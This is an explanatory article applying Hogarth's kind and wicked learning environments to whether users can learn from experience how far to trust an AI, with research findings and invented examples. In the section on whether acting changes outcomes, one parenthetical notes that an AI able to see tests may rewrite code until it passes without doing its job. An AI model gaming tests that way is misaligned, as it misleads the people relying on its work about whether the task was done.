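# Kind and Wicked Learning Environments: When Experience Can Teach People How Far to Trust AI

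## Learning environments and trust in AI: the basic ideas

In the psychology of judgment, a learning environment is the set of conditions under which people gain experience, meaning which cases they meet and what they later find out about each one. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment kind when it gives people what they need for accurate judgments, and wicked when it leaves them ignorant or misleads them. He was writing about human intuition, well before today's AI systems. But many organisations now expect that people who use an AI tool for long enough will learn when to rely on it. Hogarth's distinction bears directly on that expectation, because people will learn this in some settings, while in others long use will make them more confident but no better informed.

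Hogarth introduced wicked environments with a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for spotting typhoid fever early. He believed that the tongue's appearance revealed the disease, so he felt his patients' tongues before making his predictions. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) reports that he was always right. Kahneman and Klein explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that he did not wash his hands, and so he infected the patients whose illness he predicted.

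This man received feedback on his forecasts, and every outcome confirmed them. Seeing more patients would only have made him more certain. He never saw what happened to a patient whose tongue he judged suspicious but did not touch.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that recent work about AI still builds on, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator can trust an automated system but not rely on it, for instance because there is no time to engage it. Reliance on an AI means acting on its output. Over-reliance is following the output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give examples of both from older automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours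 before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person believes an AI to be in each case and how reliable it is. Checking that match requires ground truth, the correct answer to compare an output with. Learning to calibrate trust from experience requires outcome feedback, which is information received after a decision about what the right answer was. Ground truth can exist without anyone receiving it as feedback. For example, a tumour is malignant or benign whether or not a doctor orders a biopsy. The criterion used to judge outputs can also be a poor one, which is why *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) includes both the criterion's validity and performance against it in calibration.

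An invented example shows why the definition includes the words "case by case". An AI recommends whether to pay or refuse each of 100 insurance claims, and it is right on 80 of them. The claims handler believes it is right about 80 per cent of the time, so her overall trust is accurate. But the AI is right on 49 of the 50 typed claims and only 31 of the 50 handwritten ones. Because she assumes every recommendation has the same 80 per cent chance of being right, she trusts the AI too little on typed claims and too much on handwritten ones.

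Her correct overall figure also does not help her much in deciding what to do. If she follows every recommendation, she over-relies 20 times. If she instead rejects one in five at random, to match how often the AI is wrong, she will on average follow 16 wrong recommendations and reject 16 correct ones, making 32 errors instead of 20. To make fewer than 20 errors, she has to know which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

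*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, proposes measuring this by how often a person accepts correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. The handler who follows everything scores 100 per cent on the first measure and zero on the second. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly point out that people who accept everything from a highly accurate system may perform well but are merely complying with it. A questionnaire score for trust would not distinguish this compliance from appropriate reliance. The handler lacks two skills that Lee and See call resolution and functional specificity. Resolution means that a person's trust rises and falls with the system's actual capability, and functional specificity means that it attaches to particular functions or modes of the system rather than to the whole.

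If the handler would have refused a claim anyway and the AI recommends refusal, her refusal doesn't show whether she relied on the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records the person's own decision before the AI gives its advice. Over-reliance then means that the person's first decision was correct, the advice was wrong and the person switched. This definition is narrower than the everyday one and leaves out cases where the person and the AI make the same mistake.

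### Hogarth's distinction

In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, Hogarth drew the line between kind and wicked environments by the quality of feedback. In a kind environment feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links outcomes to the judgments or actions that were appropriate. In a wicked one it is poor, misleading or missing. In a passage reproduced in Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game*, he gives the meteorologist as someone well placed to learn, since she soon finds out whether her forecast was accurate, and contrasts her with the physician in an emergency room. (A wicked environment is not a "wicked problem", the planners' term for a problem that people cannot even agree how to define; a task with a perfectly clear right answer can sit in a wicked environment if nobody hears what the answer was.)

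The theory concerns intuition. *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (Hogarth, 2002) defines intuitive responses as those "reached with little apparent effort, and typically without conscious awareness." A user's sense that an AI answer looks fine or looks off is one such response. People learn these responses without trying to, and they learn bad ones just as easily. Hogarth traces the idea to his 1978 work with Hillel Einhorn, which showed that feedback can be distorted even in fairly simple tasks, often by the learner's own actions. Taking one action can prevent a person from learning what would have happened if they had taken another, and some feedback only raises confidence in a false belief.

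The later framework describes the typhoid case better than feedback quality alone does. Feedback quality is a slightly awkward fit because the physician's feedback was accurate in the narrow sense that his patients did have typhoid.

### Two settings and six ways they can relate

Hogarth and colleagues contend that people making decisions face two settings. In the learning setting, L, a person finds out how things go together. In the target setting, T, the person uses that knowledge to predict or choose. Textbook inference instead assumes a single population, in which a statistic computed from a random sample is applied to the rest. An environment is kind when the elements of L and T match apart from random error, and wicked when they differ systematically. The 2015 paper's running example is a personnel manager who uses a test to select job candidates. He has seen how past recruits with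 various scores turned out, and he wants to predict how new candidates will do.

The example also applies to the claims handler if her AI displays a confidence score beside each recommendation. The score corresponds to the selection test, and whether the recommendation is correct corresponds to job performance. Her L is the set of claims for which she has found out the right answer, and her T is the set of claims now on her desk. The insurance versions below are all invented.

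**Case A: L and T match exactly.** Test scores correlate perfectly with performance, so the manager can predict how every candidate will perform. For the handler, the confidence score would always separate right recommendations from wrong ones, in both old and new claims.

**Case B: L and T match approximately, because of random error.** Good scores usually mean good performance. The handler finds that recommendations with a score of 90 are nearly always right and that the exceptions follow no pattern. She can learn how far to trust a score of 90, though she cannot tell which of those recommendations will be wrong. Cases A and B are the kind environments, and the remaining four are wicked.

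**Case C: L is only a part of T.** The firm hired nobody who scored below 10, so the manager does not know how such people would have performed. The handler has the same problem if her company audits only the claims it pays. If she wrongly refuses a claim on the AI's advice and the customer does not appeal, she never finds out about the mistake. This is selective feedback, which means that outcomes are revealed for only some cases, usually because of the decision taken. Case C can also arise without anyone choosing it, as when someone has to predict outside the range of anything observed so far.

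**Case D: T is only a part of L.** The local university lowers its admission standards, the strongest candidates disappear from the applicant pool, and the manager does not notice. The same thing happens with AI if the insurer starts paying typed claims automatically and sends the handler only the handwritten ones. Her belief that the AI is right 80 per cent of the time was correct for the old mix but is now 18 points too high, although nobody has changed the AI. If she had kept separate impressions of typed and handwritten claims, the change would not have made her trust less accurate, which is a good practical reason to want trust to be right case by case.

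**In Case E, L and T overlap, but something systematic keeps them from matching.** The candidates whom the manager selects receive special treatment, such as excellent mentors, which inflates their performance and makes the test look better than it is. In the insurance office, investigators search claims that the AI marks as suspicious until they find an irregularity. Each discovery counts as a success for the AI, although the investigators would have found irregularities in many ordinary claims too. Self-fulfilling predictions and the typhoid physician also belong here. Hogarth and colleagues also use Case E for Cases C and D occurring together, and they regard a changing environment as a likely instance of it. An AI that its vendor updates every few months seems to fit, since only some of what users learned about the old version still holds. If the change follows a pattern that people can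 learn from experience, as the seasons do, the environment can still be kind.

**Case F: L and T have nothing in common.** The manager judges candidates by their looks, which have no relation to how they work. The handler does the same if she judges the AI's recommendations by how polished its explanations sound, and polish has no bearing on whether the recommendations are right. Even ten years of reading those explanations would then teach her nothing about the claims.

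### Noise, sample size and the assumption of a match

An environment can be unpredictable without being wicked. Kahneman and Klein count bridge and poker as games in which people can acquire real skill, even though a good player loses many hands, because skill there means recognising favourable bets. Hogarth and colleagues go further and allow that a very noisy Case B can leave a person predicting worse than some wicked environments would. They classify environments by whether the cause of the mismatch is random or systematic, not by how often the person ends up being right. If an AI's errors were entirely random, no amount of experience would let a user pick them out in advance, but with complete feedback the user would still learn the overall error rate and that nothing visible predicts the errors.

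The distinction matters because more data affects the two kinds of mismatch differently. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the AI is right on 95 per cent of the claims it recommends paying and 50 per cent of those it recommends refusing, and that the handler follows its advice but learns the outcome only of claims she pays. After 25 paid claims, her estimate of the AI's accuracy will be around 95 per cent, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 4 points. After 2,500, the estimate will still be around 95 per cent, with a standard error of less than half a point. Her estimate is now very precise, but it leaves out the refusals, half of which are wrong and none of which she has learned about. Hogarth and colleagues note that mismatches often mix random and systematic factors and that larger samples "might not help." When the missing cases differ from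 the visible ones, as here, a larger sample also does some harm, because it makes her more confident in a mistaken estimate.

According to Hogarth and colleagues, people by default apply what they have learned directly to the new situation without correcting for this, and there are three possible reasons. First, a rough match is often good enough, because the judgment only needs to point in the right direction. Second, even people who know that cases are missing have trouble correcting for them, because it is unclear, even in principle, how to adjust for observations they never made. Third, applying what they have learned takes little mental effort, whereas adjusting it requires an ability to reflect on their sources of information that they may not have. The second reason seems the most serious for users of AI. A claims handler who is warned that "you only see the paid claims" has been told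 the truth, but she still doesn't know whether to lower her trust by two points or by forty. She also won't feel that anything is wrong, because, as Kahneman and Klein observe, people can't distinguish a correct intuition from a faulty one by how it feels.

### A necessary condition

Hogarth and colleagues claim that a kind learning environment is necessary for accurate intuitive judgments, but not that it is sufficient. If the environment is kind, they write, any remaining errors must come from the person, who may for example have combined the information badly. Kahneman and Klein likewise hold that skilled intuition requires both an environment with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. They mention baseball scouts who had ample opportunity to learn but were still overly influenced by players' appearance. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a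 consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

The word "necessary" is not quite consistent with other statements in the 2015 paper. The paper describes intuitions from wicked environments as "likely to be mistaken", so some may be right. It also says that successful rules of thumb work in the overlap between L and T, so a partial match can evidently be enough for some purposes. The claim is easier to defend if it is about dependability. A user in a wicked environment may happen to trust an AI to the right degree, but the experience gives no grounds for counting on that. The claim also covers only what people absorb from experience, and it does not rule out establishing an AI's reliability by other means, such as a deliberate test.

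For someone deciding whether to put an AI in front of users, this distinction is most useful for finding the cause when users' trust turns out to be wrong. In a kind environment, people have good information but handle it badly, so training them is a sensible response. Telling people to be more careful will do little in a wicked environment, because the information itself is at fault. The claims handler, for example, would still never hear about the customers she wrongly refused, however many workshops on critical thinking she attended. Hogarth and colleagues recommend building kind environments deliberately, as two of them did in experiments with simulated experience.

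## How to tell whether a setting can teach people when to trust an AI

Someone choosing an AI tool needs to know in advance whether its users can learn from experience when to trust it. Research on human expertise is a good place to start, because psychologists have long studied which professionals improve with practice and which only become more confident.

### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

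Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman came to this question from opposite experiences. Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they saw a problem. He had expected them to choose between two options at a time. They had learned to recognise what they were facing over more than a decade of fighting fires. Other researchers in his tradition studied nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not explain at first how they did it, but when researchers questioned them about particular incidents, they identified a range of signs, some of them missing from the medical literature.

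Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he left interviews convinced that he could predict how each man would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he felt just as convinced as before. He called this the illusion of validity. His experience is also a reason to doubt that telling users an AI's error rate will change how convincing its answers feel.

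Despite these different starting points, Kahneman and Klein agreed on the two conditions above, valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them. Valid cues are identifiable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Learning them requires long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal." There are probably signs before a burning building collapses, so a fire commander has something to learn. A stock trader probably doesn't, because if public information predicted a share's price well, the price would already reflect it.

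In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that researchers disagreed so much about experts because they had studied different kinds. Those who studied decisions had looked mainly at experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who studied cognition had looked mainly at experts in static subjects such as physics. In his review, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts, among others, performed well. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly.

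Shanteau then looked for features of the tasks that separated the two groups. Experts tended to perform well when the stimuli were static, the decisions concerned things rather than behaviour, the problems were predictable and repetitive, feedback was available, and people could break the problems into parts and analyse them objectively. He also listed agreement among experts and the common use of decision aids, but these may be partly a result of expertise, since a field tends to acquire them as it matures. Repetition and feedback are more useful for judging a new AI tool, because a manager can check for both before anyone has become an expert.

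Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors may be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the rule. If they are right, whether an environment is kind has to be judged for each task rather than for medicine or accounting as a whole.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

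Weather forecasters are the standard example of people whose confidence matches their accuracy. The US National Weather Service began issuing rain probabilities nationwide in 1965. A forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain soon finds out whether it rained, and then makes another forecast. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from operational and experimental programmes that forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. Reliable here means that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast.

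Experimenters at the weather service's Denver office also asked four experienced forecasters to state how uncertain they were about temperature. Two gave ranges that they were 50 or 75 per cent sure would contain the temperature, and the other two gave probabilities for ranges of a fixed width. Daily Speculations' *Calibration of Probabilities* (2023) reprints the summary of a review of the research up to 1980. The review described weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated" and noted that they typically had several years of practice at assessing probabilities.

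Bickel and Kim (2008) compared rain forecasts made from zero to nine days ahead with the rain that fell. Their basic comparison needs only a stated probability and an outcome for each case, so anyone who records an AI's confidence scores and the right answers can do the same. But Kahneman and Klein note that even forecasters have fractionated expertise, predicting temperature and rain better than hail.

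Political experts did much worse. For *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' forecasts over almost 20 years. On a typical question, an expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes of the next election, in which a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position. Tetlock scored the forecasts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports totals of 284 experts and about 29,000 predictions. The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. On long-term forecasts, according to Kahneman and Klein, they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

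Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. Tetlock and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the study gave experts little incentive to do their best, since it promised them anonymity and had no public winners or losers.

A later tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community, did give people that incentive. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that from 2011 to 2015, five teams and a control group answered hundreds of questions, mostly about events between a month and a year away. The winning team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts. It beat the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60 per cent. Training in avoiding cognitive biases improved accuracy by about 10 per cent,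 and Tetlock and colleagues report overconfidence comparable to that of weather forecasters.

The tournament doesn't prove that feedback made the difference. Its questions were about nearer events than the earlier study's, its scoring was stricter, and its participants had more reason to try hard. The team also put its top 2 per cent of forecasters into elite groups, where they continued to excel, but Tetlock and colleagues say they don't yet know how much the "super" label helped. Hogarth's personnel manager faced the same problem with recruits who were given excellent mentors. Still, the contrast with the earlier study is large enough to show that "politics" is too broad a category to call kind or wicked.

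### Learning the AI's errors

These researchers studied people learning about fires, patients, rain and governments. Applying their conclusions to AI is an argument, not one of their findings. To know when to rely on an AI, a person has to learn its pattern of errors, which is a different subject from the domain the AI works in, with its own cues and feedback. A setting that is kind for learning a skill can therefore be wicked for learning when to trust an AI.

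Grain inspectors are on Shanteau's favourable list. Suppose that for years a laboratory tested every load one inspector graded, and she became very good. Her employer then introduces an AI that grades grain from photographs and, to save money, sends the laboratory only the loads that the AI marks as poor. She learns of every good load that the AI wrongly marked as poor, but not of the poor loads that it wrongly passed, which go straight into the silo. Grain is as easy to learn about as before, but her experience may now make the AI look more reliable at passing loads than it is. She could catch these mistakes by grading every load herself, but then the AI would save her no work.

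A setting can also teach people how far to trust an AI without teaching them to do the task themselves. Kahneman and Klein regard the prices of individual shares as close to unpredictable, so a trader has almost no skill to acquire. Suppose an AI announces each morning whether a certain share will rise that day, and the trader sees the answer every evening, whether or not she followed the advice. After 250 trading days the AI has been right 130 times, or 52 per cent, which coin-tossing could easily produce. The trader has correctly learned to give the AI's predictions no weight, though she has learned nothing about how to predict shares.

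### Five questions to ask about a setting

Hogarth wrote a checklist for people deciding whether to trust their intuitions, which Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* reproduces. He tells readers to ask how often they have made this kind of judgment, whether they really know their track record, whether the feedback was clear, prompt and free of self-fulfilling prophecies, and what part luck played. The questions below adapt his approach to someone relying on an AI.

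| Question | Unfavourable answer | Effect on learning from use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the AI's errors follow cues the user can see? | No | Rules out learning which outputs to doubt; the user can still learn an average error rate |
| 2. Does the user ever learn the right answer? | No | Rules out learning from outcomes altogether |
| 3. Does the answer come while the same AI version is in use? | No | Slows learning; rules it out only if nothing carries over to the next version |
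| 4. Does the answer come for all kinds of case? | No | Rules out learning about the missing kinds |
| 5. Does acting on the output change the outcome? | Yes | Makes outcomes misleading unless the user has a fair comparison |

Two invented examples show how to apply the questions. In the first, a programmer asks an AI to write functions (small units of code) and runs each one against good tests that a colleague wrote beforehand. In the second, a partner in an investment fund asks an AI which start-ups to back.

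**Do the errors follow visible cues?** In her first month the programmer collects 200 functions. Of these, 160 do ordinary work, and 8 of them fail their tests. The other 40 handle dates and time zones, and 16 of them fail. She knows from her own request whether a function involves dates, so she can learn to expect about 40 per cent of those functions to fail and 5 per cent of the rest. The investor's AI may also have a visible weakness, such as overrating founders who write well. But any cues to its mistakes are likely to be faint, because much of what ruins a young company happens after the decision to fund it.

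Experience is a poor way to find weak cues. Kahneman and Klein explain that statistical analysis is more likely than a person to detect them, and that an algorithm then applies them consistently. If an AI failed on 14 per cent of one kind of case and 10 per cent of another, a user would probably never notice the difference, but an analyst with a large enough log of outputs and right answers could. So when cues are weak, it makes sense to have someone analyse the log and tell users what they find.

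**Does the user ever learn the right answer?** This question comes first because without right answers nobody can find out whether the errors follow a cue. The programmer gets a pass or a fail for every function. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a software developer's blog post, calls computer science a kind environment partly because compilers and interpreters highlight errors immediately. But these tools mostly catch code that breaks the rules of the language, and tests are needed to show whether the code does its job. If no test includes a leap year, a function that mishandles leap years will pass. So the programmer learns whether the AI's code passes the tests, which is worth knowing only if the tests are good. She also has to look at the results to learn from them, and Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge.

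The investor eventually learns what became of the companies she funded, but she may still not know whether the AI was right. A company that survives for ten years without repaying its investors is a success to its employees but a failure to the fund. Unless she decides what counts as success before the results arrive, she can interpret almost any outcome as support for the AI's advice.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, give a theoretical reason why missing answers matter so much. A person who knows all the previous outcomes each time she assigns a new probability can always expect to be calibrated. Without that feedback, she can expect to be calibrated on a set of events she regards as interchangeable only if she also regards them as independent of one another. An AI's recommendations are not usually independent in this way, because they all depend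 on how good the AI is, which is unknown. If the investor gives every recommendation a 70 per cent chance of being right and the true figure is 50, she will be 20 points too confident in all of them, and judging more recommendations will not make those errors cancel out.

**Does the answer come while the same version is in use?** The programmer finds out within seconds whether the AI was right, but the investor may wait eight years, and by then the vendor will probably have replaced her AI several times. If the answer comes before the version is replaced, the delay only slows her learning. If it comes later, she is learning about a product she no longer uses, and she does not know how much of the lesson still applies.

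**Does feedback come for all kinds of case?** The programmer tests every function before deciding whether to keep it, so she learns whether it works even if she rejects it. If she also asks the AI to design a whole system, which her tests do not cover, she cannot assume that it is equally reliable there. *Kind and Wicked* treats the design of large systems as often wicked. The investor's fund receives 500 proposals a year, of which the AI recommends 20 and she backs 10. She gets no regular news of the 480 it advised against, although rejecting a brilliant company among them could be its most expensive mistake. She may read in a newspaper about a rejected company that became famous, but newspapers seldom report on those that quietly closed, so counting these stories would bias her experience in the other direction, against the AI.

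**Does acting on the output change the outcome?** Running a test does not change whether a function was correct. (If an AI can see the tests and rewrite its code until they pass, though, the code may fit the tests without doing its job as well.) The investor's decision does affect the outcome, because funding brings a company money, advice and introductions. This matters because she wants to know whether the AI picks better companies than she would have picked without it, not just how funded companies perform. If the fund's support helps any company that receives it, the AI's choices will look good even if they are random. She would need to fund some companies chosen in another way and compare the results.

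Good answers to some questions do not make up for a bad answer to another. Faster feedback on paid claims, for instance, would not help the insurance claims handler learn about the claims she refuses. Averaging the five answers into a score would hide this, so a list of the kinds of case users can and cannot learn about is more useful.

The answers also apply to a particular use of the AI, not to the AI itself. The programmer and the investor could be using the same model, and could even be the same person, who writes software for the fund and also reads proposals. Kahneman worries about professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks and then feel equally confident about long-term ones, where feedback is sparse and late. A person who has watched an AI pass hundreds of coding tests might well make a similar mistake when it recommends a start-up.

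### Objections to the distinction

Commoncog, a business publication, objects to treating a whole field as kind or wicked. It distinguishes a wicked environment from an ill-structured one, where a concept such as "competitive advantage" takes very different forms from case to case. Investing is ill-structured, but investors who keep journals of their decisions and study past cases can build a kinder environment within it. By contrast, diseases have valid signs, but a hospital emergency room is still wicked because the staff rarely see how their patients fare after they leave.

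An experiment reported in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* supports the view that people can become expert in problems without a clear structure. Experts and novices worked on a complex, moderately ill-structured problem. The experts used fewer but more informative cues, and their judgments were more accurate and agreed more closely with one another.

This objection is right about fields, which is a good reason to ask the five questions about one use of an AI at a time. But Commoncog goes too far when it concludes that it doesn't matter how wicked a domain is because people can always construct kinder environments. The investor's journal would stop her misremembering what the AI advised and why she agreed, but she still wouldn't learn what the 480 companies would have done with her money. Better feedback also can't create valid cues where there are none, as the trader found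 with her 250 daily predictions.

Another objection is that users may not need a kind environment, only a sensible rule such as "check every date calculation". Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer have argued that rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information can predict well in uncertain conditions. Hogarth and colleagues reply that such rules work in the overlap between the two settings. For example, choosing the option whose name one recognises succeeds if recognition correlates with what one is trying to predict.

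That explains why a rule can work, but not how a user would know which rule to adopt. Research on statistical rules suggests an answer. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with mechanical ones. The mechanical judgments were better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in only 8. But the conditions for building such a rule include a reliable way to measure the right answer, a body of similar cases and little chance that changing circumstances will make the rule obsolete. The five questions cover much the same conditions. However, one team can collect the answers once and give everyone the resulting rule, so each user does not have to learn it alone. The objection is therefore partly right, because users can rely on an AI sensibly in a setting that teaches them nothing, provided that somebody else has had access to the right answers.

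The most troublesome objection is that people may label a setting kind or wicked only after they know how things turned out. Kahneman and Klein are open to it because they infer from experts' consistent failure that long-range politics is unpredictable, then use that to explain the failure. They also say that Tetlock's result was not obvious when he began. The later forecasting tournament would have surprised anyone who had dismissed political forecasting in general after reading his early findings.

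Their argument about shares is better protected, because it rests on how markets set prices and not on how badly traders have done. Questions 2 to 5 are similarly protected. A manager can answer them before anyone uses the AI, by tracing where each right answer comes from, when it arrives, which cases it covers and what happens to a case once somebody acts on the output. Only the first question requires data on the AI's errors, which the manager can get by running the AI on cases whose right answers are already known.

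The manager can then test her diagnosis with a prediction. Before the programmer starts work, the manager might write down that within a month the programmer will have learned to doubt the AI's date functions, but that her trust in its system designs will be no more accurate than on the first day. If her trust in the designs becomes accurate through ordinary use alone, the diagnosis was mistaken.

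The framework is less helpful in borderline cases. Hogarth and colleagues accept that kindness and wickedness vary by degree, but they aim only to classify environments and do not say how much mismatch is too much. If a user learns the right answer in 90 per cent of cases, the other 10 per cent may be harmless or may contain nearly all of the AI's serious errors. Someone has to check a sample of those cases to find out.

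## How much feedback is needed, and what delay does to it

A programmer who tests every function as soon as the AI writes it has about the best feedback a user can get, but even she may learn slowly. In experiments where people see the right answer after every decision, they respond to it unevenly. Simple arithmetic shows that an ideal learner would also need more cases than most users probably expect. If the answers come late, users have to work out what caused each outcome, and by then they may be using a different AI.

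### Prompt answers about speed dates

In two experiments, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*) asked 1,511 people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Each participant judged 12 couples, two of them for practice, and gave each a percentage chance. They then saw the same couples again with an AI's prediction for each and could revise their own. The AI was correct for about 79 per cent of couples outside its training data, and on average it was more accurate than the participants.

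Half of the experimental conditions included feedback, which told participants after each revised prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date. The researchers also varied whether participants saw a chart showing which factors influenced the AI's predictions. They measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's prediction as a fraction of the gap between that prediction and their own first one. Someone who first predicts 40 per cent, sees the AI's prediction of 80 and settles on 60 has a weight of 0.5. A weight above 1 means the person went past the AI's prediction, and a weight below 0 means they moved away from it.

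Feedback raised the weight participants gave to advice by roughly 0.3 of a standard deviation in both experiments. The charts had a smaller, unreliable effect. Feedback improved accuracy much less than it increased reliance. It reduced participants' errors by about 0.16 of a standard deviation in the first experiment and by about 0.05 in the second, where the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

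Part of the explanation is that feedback made people more extreme in both directions. The share of predictions that went past the AI's rose from 8.5 to 21.3 per cent, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2 to 6.6 per cent. When following the AI had made a prediction worse, participants relied on it less for the next couple, and their next prediction tended to be worse too. They were overreacting to weak evidence. If the AI gives a couple a 70 per cent chance of meeting again and they don't, that is very little evidence of how good its prediction for the next couple will be.

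The damage from overshooting is harder to judge, because Ahn and colleagues scored predictions mainly by absolute error, which favours extreme answers. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a prediction of 100 per cent has an expected error of 0.30, while the accurate prediction of 70 per cent has one of 0.42. In their regression, the benefit of the AI's advice peaks at a weight of about 2, so moving moderately past the AI's prediction did not hurt people's scores.

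The weight of advice, like a questionnaire score for trust, cannot measure whether people learned which predictions to trust, because it rises whenever they move further towards the AI's prediction, right or wrong. People also had little chance to learn this in the experiment, since an AI with 79 per cent accuracy makes only about two mistakes in ten couples.

### What happens to a belief after each answer

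*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports a later experiment, in which 240 people used a simulated assistant scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. In each of ten trials per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. Whichever they chose, they then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time. Each task was therefore a kind environment for learning the AI's average accuracy.

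To judge how much people should have learned, the researchers used a standard formula. Statisticians call it Beta-Bernoulli updating, because each answer is simply right or wrong (a Bernoulli outcome) and a beta distribution describes the learner's uncertainty about how often it will be right:

$$p(c,f)=\frac{S\,p_0+c}{S+c+f}$$

Here $p_0$ is the person's starting belief, $c$ is the number of right answers since then and $f$ is the number of wrong ones. $S$ is the strength of the starting belief, measured in imaginary cases. A person who starts at 70 per cent with $S = 10$ reasons as if she had already seen ten answers, seven of them right. One wrong answer would lower her belief to 7/11, or about 64 per cent, and one right answer would raise it to 8/11, or about 73 per cent. With $S = 100$, a wrong answer would lower it by less than one point.

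The researchers estimated $S$ by asking people before each task what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer. They then compared the changes people reported with the changes given by the formula. The slope was about a half, where a slope of 1 would mean that the reported changes were as large as the formula's on average. This suggests that people learn from an AI's successes and failures about half as fast as the formula implies.

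*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, August 2026), a reanalysis by the same team, complicates this conclusion. The report did not change after feedback in 67.3 per cent of the 7,200 trials. The slope was 0.494 across all the reports that could be compared with the formula, but 0.949 among those that changed. The "half speed" is therefore an average of many reports that did not change and a smaller number that changed almost as much as the formula implies.

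They warn against treating 0.949 as the speed at which people learn, because the calculation excludes every report that did not change. If a random third of reports had changed, the overall slope would be only about 0.31. The actual slope is probably higher, because reports changed more often after surprising feedback, which is also when the formula gives the largest changes.

A person may also have learned something even if her report does not change. Suppose a participant believes that the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, with $S = 20$, and the AI gives another right answer. The formula raises her belief to 19/21, or 90.5 per cent, and she may reasonably leave the slider at 90. After five right answers in a row the formula gives 92 per cent, although no single trial changed her belief enough to report. People may also round their answers or get tired of adjusting a slider 30 times.

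But these explanations may not cover everyone. Some participants never moved the slider in 30 trials, though the feedback they saw was just as surprising as what the others saw. They started about 30 points away from the AI's actual accuracy and stayed there, while the others started about as far away and came within about 21 points by the end of a task. This looks like a failure to learn, but people who learned something and didn't bother to move the slider would have produced the same data.

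A manager who surveys users' trust every month has the same problem, because unchanged results could have several explanations. The slider still measured something, since participants who reported more confidence in the AI also let it answer more often.

Even someone who followed the formula perfectly would learn slowly. If she starts at 60 per cent with $S = 10$ and sees an AI get nine out of ten answers right, her estimate should rise to 15/20, or 75 per cent. She would need to see about 140 answers at that rate to reach 88 per cent. A learner whose estimate is 15 points below the AI's observed accuracy after ten trials is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

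### How many checked cases it takes

Suppose the insurance claims handler has heard that her AI is right 80 per cent of the time, when it is actually right 90 per cent of the time. (All the insurance and programming figures here are invented.) Checking ten recommendations will hardly help her tell which figure is correct. An AI with 90 per cent accuracy has a 74 per cent chance of getting at least nine of them right, but an AI with 80 per cent accuracy still has a 38 per cent chance.

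To find out how many cases she needs, a statistician first decides how often the test may go wrong. By the usual convention, it should reject the 80 per cent figure only 5 per cent of the time if that figure is true, counting errors in both directions. It should also have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if the AI's accuracy is really 90 per cent. The standard approximation is then:

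$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+0.84\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}\right)^2}{(0.9-0.8)^2}\approx107$$

If she instead believes 90 per cent and the truth is 80, she needs about 86 cases to discover it. The number depends mostly on the size of the difference. Telling 90 per cent from 85 takes several times as many cases, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

These numbers apply to a single accuracy rate. If the handler wants separate estimates for typed and handwritten claims, she needs enough checked cases of each, which can take a long time. A large difference between two kinds of case shows up much sooner. The programmer's AI failed on 5 per cent of ordinary functions and 40 per cent of those involving dates. About 22 functions of each kind are enough to tell those rates apart by the same standard. Since one function in five involves dates, the programmer will have 22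 of them after about 110 functions, or just over half a month.

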